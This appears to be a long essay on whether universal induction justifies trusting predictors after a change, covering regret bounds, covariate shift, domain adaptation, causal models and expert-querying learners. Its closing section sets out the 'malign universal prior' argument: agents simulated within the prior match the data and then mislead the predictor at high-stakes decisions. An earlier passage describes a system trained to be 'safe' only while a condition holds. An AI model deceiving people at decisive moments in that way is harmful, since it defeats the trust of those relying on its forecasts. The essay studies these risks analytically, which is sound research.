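However, a simple rival can outperform a persistently overconfident predictor. Suppose the predictor's forecasts of 0.99 come true only half the time, and the pool also contains a copy that assigns 0.5 whenever the original assigns 0.99. The copy gains about 2.3 bits per forecast on average, so even if it started with a thousandth of the original's weight, it would overtake the original after about five such forecasts. Low regret against a rich enough pool therefore gives some reason to trust a predictor's probabilities on average over its record. But for the commuter, the morning of a change may not resemble that average.

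Sterkenburg objects to calling an optimality argument merely pragmatic. He thinks that a guarantee of success whenever success is possible is a reason that bears on knowledge. This seems right, since a method without that guarantee would be worse at finding the truth. But the commuter doesn't know whether success is possible tomorrow. "Success" also has to mean low total loss, because, as Sterkenburg notes elsewhere, a mixture may fail to converge on a sequence even when some predictor in its pool converges on it.

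Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that universal induction is the best method available, and they accept that the best predictor can still be dangerously wrong. In their example, an AI system is trained on safe responses while some condition E holds, and E fails after training. The system has equally been trained on "saferous" responses, which they define as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. They remark that even a maximally intelligent predictor must stay uncertain about such things, and this leads them to propose agents that avoid novel and risky actions.

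### Acting without believing

A defender can reply that people have to act, and that they can act on a forecast without believing it. The commuter must leave home at some time. If no method she could use would do much better than universal induction, she has no reason to switch, whatever she believes about tomorrow. Reichenbach's physician reasons the same way when he operates without expecting the patient to live.

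The reply that no better option is available justifies operating on the sick man because he will die without the operation. It wouldn't justify operating on a healthy man. Similarly, a walker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom can decline to eat it. Whether she should depends on how likely it is to poison her, and she can't work that out just from knowing that her identification method is the best available.

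Suppose a bookmaker doubles any money placed on the right outcome, and a bettor divides all her money between "early" and "late" in proportion to the mixture's probabilities. She will always have at least 1/1,024 of what she would have had by following the best of the 1,024 predictors. If she is forced to bet, this guarantee is a good reason to use the mixture. But after two late buses, each of which the mixture gave a probability of 0.01, she has 0.04% of her money left. She would have kept all of it by not betting.

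The reply also works only if the regret bound covers the choices people actually make, and often it doesn't. The commuter must either leave at eight o'clock or not; she can't put 99% of her weight on leaving. Ebtekar and colleagues note that Theorem 3 fails if the predictor must commit to 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of mistakes. An opponent who chooses the data can make every guess wrong, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1", which use no information about the data, is right at least half the time. They doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since constructing it means anticipating an incomputable predictor. That is plausible, but it is a belief about nature, and the argument from optimality was not supposed to depend on one. The commuter could instead choose at random, with odds set by the mixture. Sterkenburg explains that the guarantee then holds on average,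 though Schurz objects that this assumes the events don't depend on her random choice.

### A best method that nobody can run

The universal predictor is incomputable from any vantage point. Sterkenburg observes that it therefore can't be the best method available if only methods that people can run count as available. If incomputable methods count too, the universal predictor is available but isn't the best. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a procedure that approximates it closely enough to predict the sequence that Putnam's recipe would build against it. On that sequence, the procedure beats the universal predictor by at least one bit at every step. They answer that the procedure is no practical threat because its running time grows faster than any computable function, but the universal predictor is no more practical.

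The argument therefore applies to a forecaster in use only if one can show that a method which runs in reasonable time has low regret against the other methods people could have run. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs side by side and gives each n-bit beginning of a program a share 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. It competes with every short and fast predictor, but competing with a 30-bit predictor takes about a billion times as long as running it alone. They suggest that general-purpose AI systems can aim at the bound in Theorem 3 at least when they have far more computing power than the rival. Theorem 3 gives a real system no guarantee against rivals with similar resources. Schurz's theorem does give such a guarantee, because a laptop can average 1,024 forecasts, but it covers only the 1,024 methods that somebody chose to put in the pool.

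## The view that trust needs a known link between training and use

Some philosophers and statisticians think that extrapolation needs a particular fact about how the new cases relate to the old ones, and that no general theorem can replace it. On this view, a walker deciding whether to trust the mushroom app in Japan is right to ask a botanist whether any poisonous Japanese species looks like an edible Scottish one.

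### Curie's crystals

The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, defends this view for induction in general. One of his examples is Marie Curie's work on radium. Working with only a few tenths of a gram, she reported in her 1903 dissertation that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. Ten years later Ernest Rutherford stated this as a fact about radium salts in general, although hardly anyone had seen one.

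A chemist who examines one grain of table salt concludes that every grain belongs to the cubic system, a family of shapes with three equal axes at right angles. She doesn't conclude that every grain is a perfect cube, even if the one she examined is. Both inferences would have the form "some As are B, so all As are B", so that form can't be what makes the first one good. Crystallographers took generations to find descriptions that generalise like this.

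Around 1800, René Just Haüy proposed that each substance is built from tiny blocks of a single shape. If he had been right, chemists could have deduced a substance's crystal form from one good sample. But they found exceptions, such as carbon, which forms both graphite and diamond, so they could say only that a substance generally has one crystal form. Curie reduced the remaining risk by comparing radium with barium, since chemists already knew that similar elements tend to form similar crystals. If radium chloride had turned out to have a second form, barium chloride would probably have had one too, and her claim that the two form similar crystals would still have been true.

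Norton concludes that facts about a subject justify inferences about it, and that "all induction is local". One advantage of this view is that people can reduce the risk of a mistake by investigating those facts, for example by checking whether a salt has more than one form.

He also thinks that Bayesian convergence results solve the wrong problem. Suppose each sample would show the expected form with probability ½ even if the generalisation were false. Then n samples multiply the odds in its favour by 2ⁿ, which eventually outweighs any starting odds. But Curie had only a few samples. After three, someone who began 50% confident in the generalisation would be 89% confident, while someone who began at 1% would reach only 7.5%. All her samples were also in Paris, and the same calculation would support the claim that all radium chloride is in Paris. Chemists reject that claim because they know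 that a salt's chemistry determines its crystal form but not its location.

A universalist can answer part of this. If the predictor's information includes the chemistry of 1903, the comparison with barium takes few bits to express, and the predictor may start with odds close to Curie's. Norton grants that a probabilistic analysis could include the chemistry, but he thinks the chemistry would then provide all the support and the numbers would add only an illusion of precision.

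### Errors that nobody corrects

Local facts matter most when the predictor doesn't find out whether it was right. Suppose the mushroom app gives a weight of 0.9 to a rule that calls a certain white mushroom edible, and 0.1 to a rule that correctly calls it poisonous. If the app receives the right answer after each photograph, it loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on the first photograph. The answer eliminates the false rule, so the app loses nothing more, and its total loss equals the regret bound for a rule of weight 0.1. If the app never receives an answer, it loses 3.3 bits on every photograph, or about 33,000 bits over 10,000 photographs.

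Domination still holds in the second case. The mixture gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that all 10,000 white mushrooms are poisonous, so its loss on the complete list of answers is also 3.3 bits. The proof of Solomonoff's bound divides this loss among single predictions, each of which uses all the earlier answers. The first prediction gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.1 and the rest give it 1, because the first answer rules out the false rule. Without the answers, the app gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.1 every time, and the theorem doesn't limit the sum of those losses.

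Predictions about actions that nobody takes have the same gap. Suppose the commuter believes that the train is always late, so she always takes the bus. Her experience will be the same whether or not she is right. Leike collects results on how an agent can learn the value of its own policy, meaning how well it will do if it keeps acting as it does. These results don't ensure that it learns how well it would do by acting differently. He also proves that with an unlucky prior, a Bayesian agent that uses universal induction to choose its actions can misbehave drastically.

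The agent could try other actions, but exploring can lead it into traps. Leike proves that the average regret of an agent that explores by Thompson sampling (acting on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its beliefs) shrinks to zero, provided the environment lets it recover from its mistakes. This result would cover the commuter trying the train, but not a walker trying unknown mushrooms, who might not survive a mistake.

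### Reweighting the training data

Statisticians have worked out what can be proved about a predictor that isn't told the right answers while in use. In the simplest case, called covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others less so, but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, the app's developers might test it on 1,000 labelled photographs, mostly from pine woods, and people might then use it mostly in beech woods.

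| | Pine woods | Beech woods |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled photographs | 90% | 10% |
| Share of photographs in use | 10% | 90% |
| Weight (second row divided by first) | 1/9 | 9 |
| Errors on labelled photographs | 18 of 900 | 20 of 100 |

The app's error rate on the labelled photographs is 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%. To estimate its error rate in use, the developers multiply each error by its weight. This gives 18 × 1/9 + 20 × 9 = 182 errors per 1,000, or 18.2%. The method works because

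q(x) × e(x) = p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × e(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input x in training and in use, and e(x) is the error rate on it. The developers can also retrain the app with these weights, so that it fits beech woods better. But 90% of the estimate's weight comes from 100 photographs, and it is about as uncertain as an estimate from roughly a hundred photographs taken in the new proportions.

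The formula also requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is, a requirement called the support condition. If a fifth of the photographs in use come from bamboo groves and none of the labelled ones do, the weight for bamboo would be 0.2 divided by zero. The app's error rate on those photographs could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall error rate is uncertain by 20 percentage points.

The developers can estimate the weights and notice the bamboo using only unlabelled photographs from Japan. But unlabelled photographs can't show whether mushrooms that look the same have the same names in both countries. If a Japanese lookalike is poisonous, the reweighted estimate is wrong, and the developers can't detect the error from their data.

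### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that people train on plentiful labelled data and then use on a different distribution, with few labels or none. Tian (2024) gives a version of their bound in a set of lecture notes. With high probability, the error rate in use of a rule fitted to the training data is at most the sum of four terms:

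- the lowest error rate that any rule in the chosen class has on the training distribution;
- 2C√(V/n), where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant and V measures how flexible the class is (roughly, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way);
- the average difference between the right answers in training and in use, over the training inputs;
- the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs.

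More training data shrink only the second term. In the woodland example, the distance is 0.8 if each kind of wood contains the same mushrooms in both settings and the photographs show which kind of wood it is. The first two terms together are an upper limit on the app's error rate in training. Replacing them with the known rate of 3.8% gives a limit of 83.8% on the error rate in use, although the true rate is 18.2%. The bound is correct but loose, because it covers the case where the app is wrong on every input that has become more common.

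Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues recognised in an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, that the choice of features can reduce the distance. If the app ignores the background and looks only at the mushroom, the change of woodland may no longer affect its inputs. But the background might have been the only way to distinguish a poisonous species from an edible one. Removing it would then reduce the fourth term but increase the third.

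The bound would be false if either of its last two terms were removed. If the same mushrooms grow in both countries but all the names are swapped, the distance is zero, and an app that was perfect in training is always wrong in use. If the names agree but no Japanese mushroom looks like a Scottish one, the third term is zero, and the app may also always be wrong.

No training method can solve this problem without an assumption about how the answers in the two settings are related. Two possible Japans could look identical in photographs, even though a certain white mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other. The developers would have the same labelled Scottish photographs and the same unlabelled Japanese ones in both, so any given method would produce the same app in both. The app's error rates on the white mushroom in the two Japans add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.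 A larger network, more unlabelled photographs or a universal prior wouldn't help. The argument resembles the count of functions by Ebtekar and colleagues.

### What stays the same after an intervention

Which link to assume often depends on what causes what. Suppose that 20% of the mushrooms in the training data are poisonous, but 60% of those with red caps are. Someone then dyes every cap red. The training data fit either of two causal explanations. If a mushroom's species determines both its colour and its poison, a red cap is no longer evidence of poison, and the right probability of poison is now 20%. If the red pigment is itself the poison and the dye contains it, the right probability is 60%.

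Dyeing the caps is an intervention, a change that someone imposes on one variable from outside. A causal model specifies which variables affect which, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention replaces one of these causal mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. The unchanged mechanisms are the link between training and use, because anyone with the causal model can work out the new probabilities from them.

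Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a converse for an agent that knows what has changed and must make a decision without retraining. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below that of the best possible decision rule. If the agent has no regret after every local intervention (one that doesn't depend on other variables in the model) and every random mixture of them, then in almost all decision problems of the kind they study, one can work out the whole causal model of the variables that affect its score from its decisions alone. If its regret is small, one can work out an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, though weak causal links may be missing. An approximate causal model is also sufficient for low regret.

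A simplified version of one of their examples shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Before seeing each patient in a ward, a doctor guesses whether the patient has an infection, and she scores a point for each correct guess. She then moves to a ward where a treatment has cured each infection with probability p. If the infection rate was θ before treatment, it is now (1 − p)θ, and she should guess "infected" only while this is above ½. If she guesses optimally and changes her answer at p = 0.375, then θ must be 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = ½. An observer can repeat the test in wards where everyone has been vaccinated. If the doctor changes her answer at a different p, the vaccine affects infection.

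The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce a robust agent. In the dye example, the training data don't reveal the causal direction, so no method can guarantee the right probability without a further assumption. Richens and Everitt note that unlabelled data from after a shift can sometimes help. For example, if red caps become more common when poisonous species do, that is evidence that species affects colour. Their theorem also requires robustness to interventions on every variable in the environment, which no real system has shown. They expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal model. Some changes, such as a new way of selecting which cases to examine, aren't naturally described as interventions.

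The 2024 proof covers only decisions that don't influence the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent able to achieve many different multi-step goals in a fixed environment must have learned approximately how its actions change that environment, though an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) weakens the requirement from low regret on every goal to low regret on average, and allows the agent to act at random. Working out the agent's answers to counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment, still requires further assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops the assumption that the agent knows which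 environment it is in, so whatever it knows about the environment must be in its memory.

All these theorems assume that an agent performs well in many situations and prove something about what it has learned. Someone deciding whether to use an agent in a new situation doesn't yet know whether it will perform well there.

### Asking an expert

A predictor can also ask a human expert when it is unsure. The Bayesian learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does this while trying to act as the expert would.

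The learner has a countable list of models of the expert, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the expert acts. Before each action, it ranks the models by weight and keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and takes the action with that probability. It asks the expert with the remaining probability, which is zero if the models agree completely. Suppose it keeps two models. One gives the expert a probability of 0.9 of picking a mushroom and 0.1 of leaving it, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8. The learner picks the mushroom with probability 0.2, leaves it with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with probability 0.7.

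Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner's probability of asking the expert goes to zero over time and that, with high probability, its behaviour gets close to the expert's. If an event would have been very unlikely with the expert acting throughout, they also put an upper limit on its probability when the learner acts. These results don't assume that the environment stays the same or restarts after a mistake, and they apply even if the learner's own actions lead to situations unlike any it has seen.

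Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with an assistant at a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves if the evidence that the recommendations don't match their tastes reaches 100 to 1. The learner began with about half a million models and α set at 10⁻¹⁴. No client left in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. The learner asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests.

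The guarantee requires the expert's true policy to be on the list, as it was in that test. If it isn't, the leading models may all make the same mistake, and the learner won't query the expert. Even a true model on the list doesn't help if the learner has stopped considering it. Suppose the true model classifies a Japanese mushroom differently from a simpler rival and takes 20 more bits to write down. If the two give the same answer for every Scottish photograph, the true model still has only about a millionth of the rival's weight when the walker reaches Japan, so α must be less than a millionth. A smaller α makes the learner safer, but the learner then queries the expert more often, because more models have to give the same answer before it acts alone. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true policy, which someone has to estimate.

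The method also needs an expert who is always available. The theorem compares the learner with the expert, so a learner that copies an expert who knows only Scottish mushrooms may copy the expert's mistakes in Japan. But with a suitable expert, the method handles unfamiliar cases without anyone specifying beforehand how they differ from familiar ones.

### Where the local facts come from

The universalist can reply that people learned all these local facts by induction. Chemists generalised from the elements they had tested, and botanists from the woods they had visited. But Ebtekar and colleagues argue from their count of functions that past experience can't be the ultimate justification for an inductive bias. On this view, Curie's inference depended on chemistry, which depended on earlier inferences, and the first of those depended on an assumption that nobody had learned.

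In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton accepts that each supporting fact needs support of its own but denies that this creates a problem like Hume's. Two critics, John Worrall and Tom Kelly, asked how induction could have started, since someone who knows only particular observations has no general fact to justify a first generalisation. Norton replies that she can use a generalisation provisionally, as a hypothesis, but must then find independent support for it or give up the conclusions she drew from it.

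Schurz and Paul Thorn objected that the supporting facts would have to become ever more general without end. Norton replies that support in a mature science runs in many directions, as with the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz supported this law with separate evidence from falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. Einstein's E = mc² later joined it to the conservation of mass, so evidence for either law now supports the other. Norton accepts that this is circular but thinks a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided. A fortune-teller who consults a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable is in a harmful circle, because many bad methods would pass the same test.

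Norton's account describes well how scientists support particular claims, but it doesn't fully answer the universalist, because the grue problem also applies to whole networks of theories. A second network could agree with present science until a certain date next year and then predict that radium chloride and barium chloride will form different crystals. It would be just as interconnected as the first. Norton argues that accumulating evidence strengthens one competing theory at the expense of the others, but no evidence from before that date can do so here. He could correctly reply that no known fact supports a change on that date, but this counts against the second network only if we assume that crystals don't change form without a cause, and that assumption is part of the first network.

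The universalist is in the same position, since a universal prior gives more weight to the first network only because its program is shorter. So the walker in Japan must rely on an unproved assumption whichever side she takes. She can check the botanist's claim about lookalikes by examining mushrooms, but she can't use data on which two rules agree to check whether the universal prior gives more weight to the right one.

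## Whether a limit on total error helps at the moment of change

Suppose a sensor on a bridge records a 1 for each lorry that gets across and a 0 for each lorry that doesn't. The bridge carries n lorries, collapses under the next one and is never repaired, so the record is n 1s followed by 0s forever. A deterministic computable source produces this record, so Solomonoff's error bound applies to it. The driver of lorry n + 1 would want to know the probability the predictor gave to a 0 just before she drove onto the bridge.

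### The probability of the first 0

After n 1s in a row, written 1ⁿ, the Solomonoff–Levin predictor gives the first 0 a probability of M(1ⁿ0)/M(1ⁿ). M(1ⁿ) is at most 1 and at least the prior probability of endless 1s, so this probability is within a constant factor of M(1ⁿ0), which is about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾.

It can't be much smaller. A program that prints n 1s and then 0s forever needs only the number n and some fixed instructions, so its weight is at least a constant times 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾.

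It can't be much larger either. None of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on is the beginning of another, so the probabilities that M gives them add up to at most 1. As with the horse race, these probabilities give a code in which the number n takes about −log₂ M(1ⁿ0) bits. A program can decode it by approximating M from below. K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n, so it exceeds the length of n's description in this code by at most a constant.

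Most numbers near a million have no description shorter than about 20 bits, and marking where the number ends usually adds several more. At 20 bits, the predictor gives the collapse a probability of about one in a million, and at 28 bits, about one in 268 million. These figures hold up to a constant factor that depends on the choice of universal computer. So for nearly every such n, the predictor gives a probability close to 1 that the lorry will get across.

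Rathmanner and Hutter defend the higher probability after a round number such as 1,000,000 by saying that simple numbers are more likely to be significant. This is plausible for a bridge designed to last a million crossings. They add that a forecaster who has lost count would average over the possible values of n, which smooths out the peaks.

The predictor loses about K(n) bits at the collapse, or 20 to 28 here, and very little at other times. Its total loss on the 1s is at most the complexity of "always 1", however many 1s there are. Its loss on the whole sequence is at most K(n) plus a constant, so its loss on all the 0s after the first is at most a constant that doesn't depend on n. After a million 1s, Laplace's rule also gives a 0 a probability of about one in a million, but it then loses about two million bits over the next million 0s because it keeps averaging them with the old 1s.

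The squared error at the collapse, summed over both symbols, is about 2. Solomonoff's limit on total squared error for this source is at least 14, so the collapse violates no theorem.

### Why a different predictor wouldn't help

A predictor that learns the pattern of 1s can't keep giving a collapse much probability. If it gives a 0 a probability of p and a 1 arrives, its loss measured with natural logarithms is at least p. So if its total loss on endless 1s is at most 10 bits, the probabilities it gives to a 0 add up to at most 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. Over a million lorries, they average less than seven in a million. For at least half of those lorries, the probability is below 14 in a million, and a collapse under any of these would cause a loss of at least 16 bits.

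This holds for every predictor, computable or not. A predictor that gave a collapse a probability of one in a thousand at every crossing would lose only ten bits when the bridge fell. But it would also lose about 1,443 bits over a million safe crossings, and it could never assign a high probability to the bridge standing forever. Defenders of universal induction value its ability to confirm laws, which requires it to give exceptions less probability, on the whole, the later they occur.

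### When predictions about the whole future converge

By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the predictor's probabilities for the whole future will converge to the true ones. The true probability that every later lorry gets across is always zero, but the predictor's probability for this event approaches 1 as safe crossings accumulate. The gap between the two therefore widens as the record grows, and starts to close only after the collapse.

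Predictions of the next symbol look much better, because before the collapse the predictor's probabilities are close to the source's for almost every lorry. An engineer who checks these forecasts against the record will find them excellent, even though the predictor is almost entirely wrong about the bridge's future.

The theorem guarantees that for each source there is a time after which the gap stays small. No single time works for every source, because for any waiting time there is a source in which the bridge falls later, so the convergence isn't uniform. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that this results from the predictor's generality. With independent draws from one fixed distribution, the typical error after n draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the universal predictor covers so many sources that there is no comparably useful bound on its error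 at a particular step.

Even if the bridge never falls, nobody can calculate how long the predictor will take to become confident of that. Suppose a program could take a number k and return a number of crossings after which the predictor's probability of any later collapse would be below 2⁻ᵏ. Then the program and k together would give a short description of a bridge that falls after exactly that many crossings. Describing k takes roughly 2 log₂ k bits, which for large k is far less than k. The predictor would therefore give a collapse at that point a probability well above 2⁻ᵏ, which contradicts the program's guarantee.

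A finite record also can't show that convergence has already happened. As in the grue problem, the 1s seen so far don't favour a source that always produces 1 over sources that change later.

### Changes that follow a rule

The collapse is hard to predict because it happens once and nothing in the record leads up to it. Suppose instead that the bridge is a swing bridge that repeatedly lets 100 lorries across and then turns away the next ten while ships pass. The record changes from 1s to 0s just as abruptly, but a short program describes the whole cycle, so after the first few changes the predictor gives the right symbol a high probability at nearly every one. If the program is 40 bits long, the predictor's total loss is at most about 40 bits, even if the bridge opens a million times.

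If ships arrive at random, the predictor can learn only how often they arrive, as with random timetable changes. If each lorry has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the bridge open, each opening adds about ten bits to the predictor's total log loss.

Whether a change counts as unannounced therefore depends on what the data include. If the record also covered 500 bridges of the same age and design, 60 of which had fallen, the predictor could learn how often such bridges fall. The driver would then have a useful estimate of her risk, though she still wouldn't know when her bridge might fall.

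### The cost of repeated changes

A pattern may change ten times in a million steps without following any rule. Sterkenburg's optimality theorem limits the universal predictor's extra loss relative to every computable rival, including one that has the dates of all the changes built in. Specifying the ten dates takes about 178 bits, because there are about 2¹⁷⁸ ways to choose them. If each change also brings a new pattern that takes 50 bits to describe, that adds 500 bits. The extra loss is therefore at most about 700 bits, or 0.0007 bits per step on average, but nearly all of it may come at or just after the ten changes.

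In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published "fixed share", a practical method for a fixed pool of predictors. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the predictors' weights by Bayes's rule, then moves a small share α of each predictor's weight to the others so that no weight gets close to zero.

This method solves the commuter's problem. Only one of her 1,024 bus predictors forecast late buses, and the ordinary mixture took about 300 mornings and nearly 2,000 bits to recover from the new timetable. With α set at 0.001, the late-bus predictor always has at least about a millionth of the weight. Its share rises to about half after three late buses and about 99% after four. Over the first 600 mornings, the method's regret against a rival who switches predictors on the right day is at most 31 bits: 10 for each of the two predictors, 10 for the switch and about one for all the mornings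 without a switch.

The forecaster has to choose α. If changes are rarer than she thought, her caution keeps adding to her error. She could instead let the share shrink as 1/t², where t is the number of steps so far. This leaves some probability that the pattern never changes again, but late changes then add more to her error.

| Method, with N predictors and k changes in T steps | Most it can lose beyond a rival who switches at the right times, in bits | Probability it gives in advance to "no further change" |
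|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | Can grow in proportion to T | 1 |
| Fixed share α | About (k + 1) log₂ N + k log₂(1/α) + 1.44αT | 0 |
| Share of 1/t² | About (k + 1) log₂ N + 2k log₂ T + 1 | Above 0 |
| Universal mixture | The complexity of the rival, including about k log₂(T/k) + 1.44k for irregular dates | Above 0 |

The universal mixture does better than the others if the dates follow a rule, because the rival then has a shorter description. The mixture also contains every computable version of the sharing methods. But unlike fixed share, which runs on a laptop, it can't be run at all. Neither method would have helped the commuter on morning 301 itself, when fixed share would still have given the late bus a probability of only about 0.01.

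Fast recovery also depends on seeing what happened. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that a predictor that learns only whether its guess was right may have to try every alternative. If the new timetable is one of 1,024 equally likely ones, a predictor that sees it incurs a loss of ten bits, while one that uses trial and error may need up to 1,023 wrong guesses to find it.

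### Bounds on the errors still to come

The driver doesn't care about the errors the predictor made long ago. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Alexey Chernov, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber look for limits on the errors that remain after a given record x. Their first result is a limit of (K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2, plus a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter rely on this limit when they claim to quantify Hume's uniformity principle.

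Just before the collapse, K(μ|x) is tiny because a short program can count the 1s in the record and place the collapse right after them. So the record seems to contain everything about the source, yet the predictor is about to lose K(n) bits. Chernov and colleagues use this example, with the two symbols swapped, to prove that a low K(μ|x) doesn't by itself make the next error small. The counting program is useless as a warning because it places the collapse at the end of whatever record it reads, so it would have predicted a collapse before every lorry.

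They therefore define a stricter conditional complexity, in which the program must output the same source for x and for every longer record that begins with x. The counting program fails because one more safe crossing changes its answer. Before the collapse, the stricter complexity is at least K(n), up to a constant. Afterwards, a program can count the 1s before the first 0, and later symbols don't change the result, so the stricter complexity falls to a constant.

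The second bound adds a term for how atypical the record is of its source. This term is the complexity of the record's randomness deficiency, log₂(M(x)/μ(x)). A fair coin shows why the bound needs such a term. Suppose the coin lands on 1 a million times. The predictor now gives another 1 a probability close to 1, though the true probability is ½. Its expected loss on the next toss is therefore at least nine bits more than that of someone who knows the coin is fair, which may exceed the complexity of a fair coin. Solomonoff's limit still holds because it averages over all possible records, and this one has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

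The second bound is most useful once a pattern has appeared in full. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one block forever, such as the record of a swing bridge that turns away one lorry after every n crossings. After one complete block, their first bound still allows about K(n) bits of error. The second allows only about K(K(n)), the complexity of the number K(n). If K(n) is 28, the second bound is the number of bits needed to describe the number 28, perhaps ten.

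Neither bound helps the driver, though. Before the collapse, both allow an error of about K(n) bits, and the predictor makes an error of that size. If the bridge will never fall, the second bound is a small constant, but she can't tell whether that case applies without knowing whether the bridge will fall.

### When one mistake costs more than all the others

Suppose a haulage firm earns £10 from each crossing and would lose £5 million in a collapse. At a collapse probability of one in 1,048,576, the expected loss is just under £5, so the firm sends the lorry. A customer then offers £2,000 to carry a flask of nuclear waste, and a collapse under that load would cost the firm £1 billion. The expected loss is about £954, less than the fee, so the firm sends that lorry too. If this is lorry 982,094, the bridge collapses and the firm loses £1 billion, having earned less than £10 million from the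 bridge.

The firm followed probabilities that were good by every bound so far. Those bounds also have versions for decisions, provided each loss lies between 0 and 1. One error measure in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* is half the squared difference, at each step, between the expected loss of someone who acts on the predictor's probabilities and that of someone who acts on the true ones. The expected total of this measure over all steps is at most K(μ) × ln 2.

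To apply the bound, the firm has to choose a unit in which its worst possible loss, £1 billion, counts as 1. An ordinary collapse then counts as 0.005. A loss of 1 subtracts only ½ from an allowance of at least 13.9, so the bound doesn't rule out the firm suffering its worst possible loss 27 times. If possible losses have no maximum, no such unit exists and the bound doesn't apply.

A limit on the number of bad forecasts helps if the stakes are unrelated to when those forecasts occur. If at most 20 of a million forecasts are badly wrong, and somebody picks the date of the dangerous load without regard to the condition of the bridge, the chance that it coincides with one of them is at most one in 50,000. But a flask of nuclear waste is heavy, and heavy loads bring down weak bridges. Carrying the waste therefore raises both the harm a bad forecast would do and the chance of one, and a predictor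 that receives only 1s and 0s cannot learn this.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that predictions from the universal prior might be wrong exactly where errors do the most harm. Mark Xu gives a clearer version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument is theoretical and quite strange, and it is about the ideal predictor.

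The universal mixture doesn't penalise programs for running slowly, so it includes programs that simulate whole universes with simple laws. Xu guesses that a universe in which intelligent agents evolve, together with a rule for reading symbols out of it, might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. Some of those agents might care about what happens in other universes and realise that anyone who uses the universal prior gives some weight to the symbols their universe produces. They would then have a reason to make those symbols match somebody's data for a long time, so that their program gains weight as any accurate source does. They would also have a reason to make the symbols depart from the data at a decision they want to influence.

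One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. This is true of the bridge, where a source needs K(n) bits to specify the date of the collapse. Xu replies that the agents' program needs no extra bits for the date, because the agents work out for themselves when to depart from the data, and that they would choose an important date.

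The agents' program still has to compete with honest ones. An honest program may also simulate a universe, but it has to specify which sensor in that universe the data come from, which could take many bits. Agents who care only about important decisions have fewer places to consider. Xu suggests that if one decision in a thousand is important, the agents gain a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits. Suppose the agents' program ends up five bits shorter than the best honest one. If these two programs hold nearly all the weight, the agents' program has about 97% of it. When it departs from the data, the predictor gives the true symbol a probability of about 3% and loses about five bits, which is well within any plausible limit.

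Critics doubt several of these steps. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the agents can't find out which features of their universe the program reads from, because nothing inside the simulation depends on the output. However clever they are, they can only guess. Christiano replies in the discussion that they can write to many possible channels at once with little effort. He adds that a program that reads from one particular camera on Earth is also very unusual among all the programs that simulate our universe, so the competing honest program has the same difficulty.

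Nostalgebraist's blog post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem. The agents live inside a computable program, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, which is uncomputable, even though they could influence that person's predictions. They could simulate someone who uses a practical approximation. But such an approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow, so the agents couldn't influence those predictions. One commenter answers that rough knowledge may be enough, since an expert on a government panel can guess how ministers will choose between the panel's members without simulating the government. Nostalgebraist responds that small errors of approximation sometimes change a system's behaviour completely, and that nobody has shown that they wouldn't here.

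Cole Wyeth once rejected the argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). People who use a predictor know that their data come from a place where someone is making predictions. The universal prior doesn't have this knowledge built in, so it treats data from the inside of a star as just as likely. Agents who look for decision makers would make up for this gap, which could give their program an advantage. But Wyeth also lists many conditions their universe would have to meet, such as being simple, producing life fairly early, and having computing power to spare for agents who care a great deal about other universes. Their program also loses weight as important moments pass without interference. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

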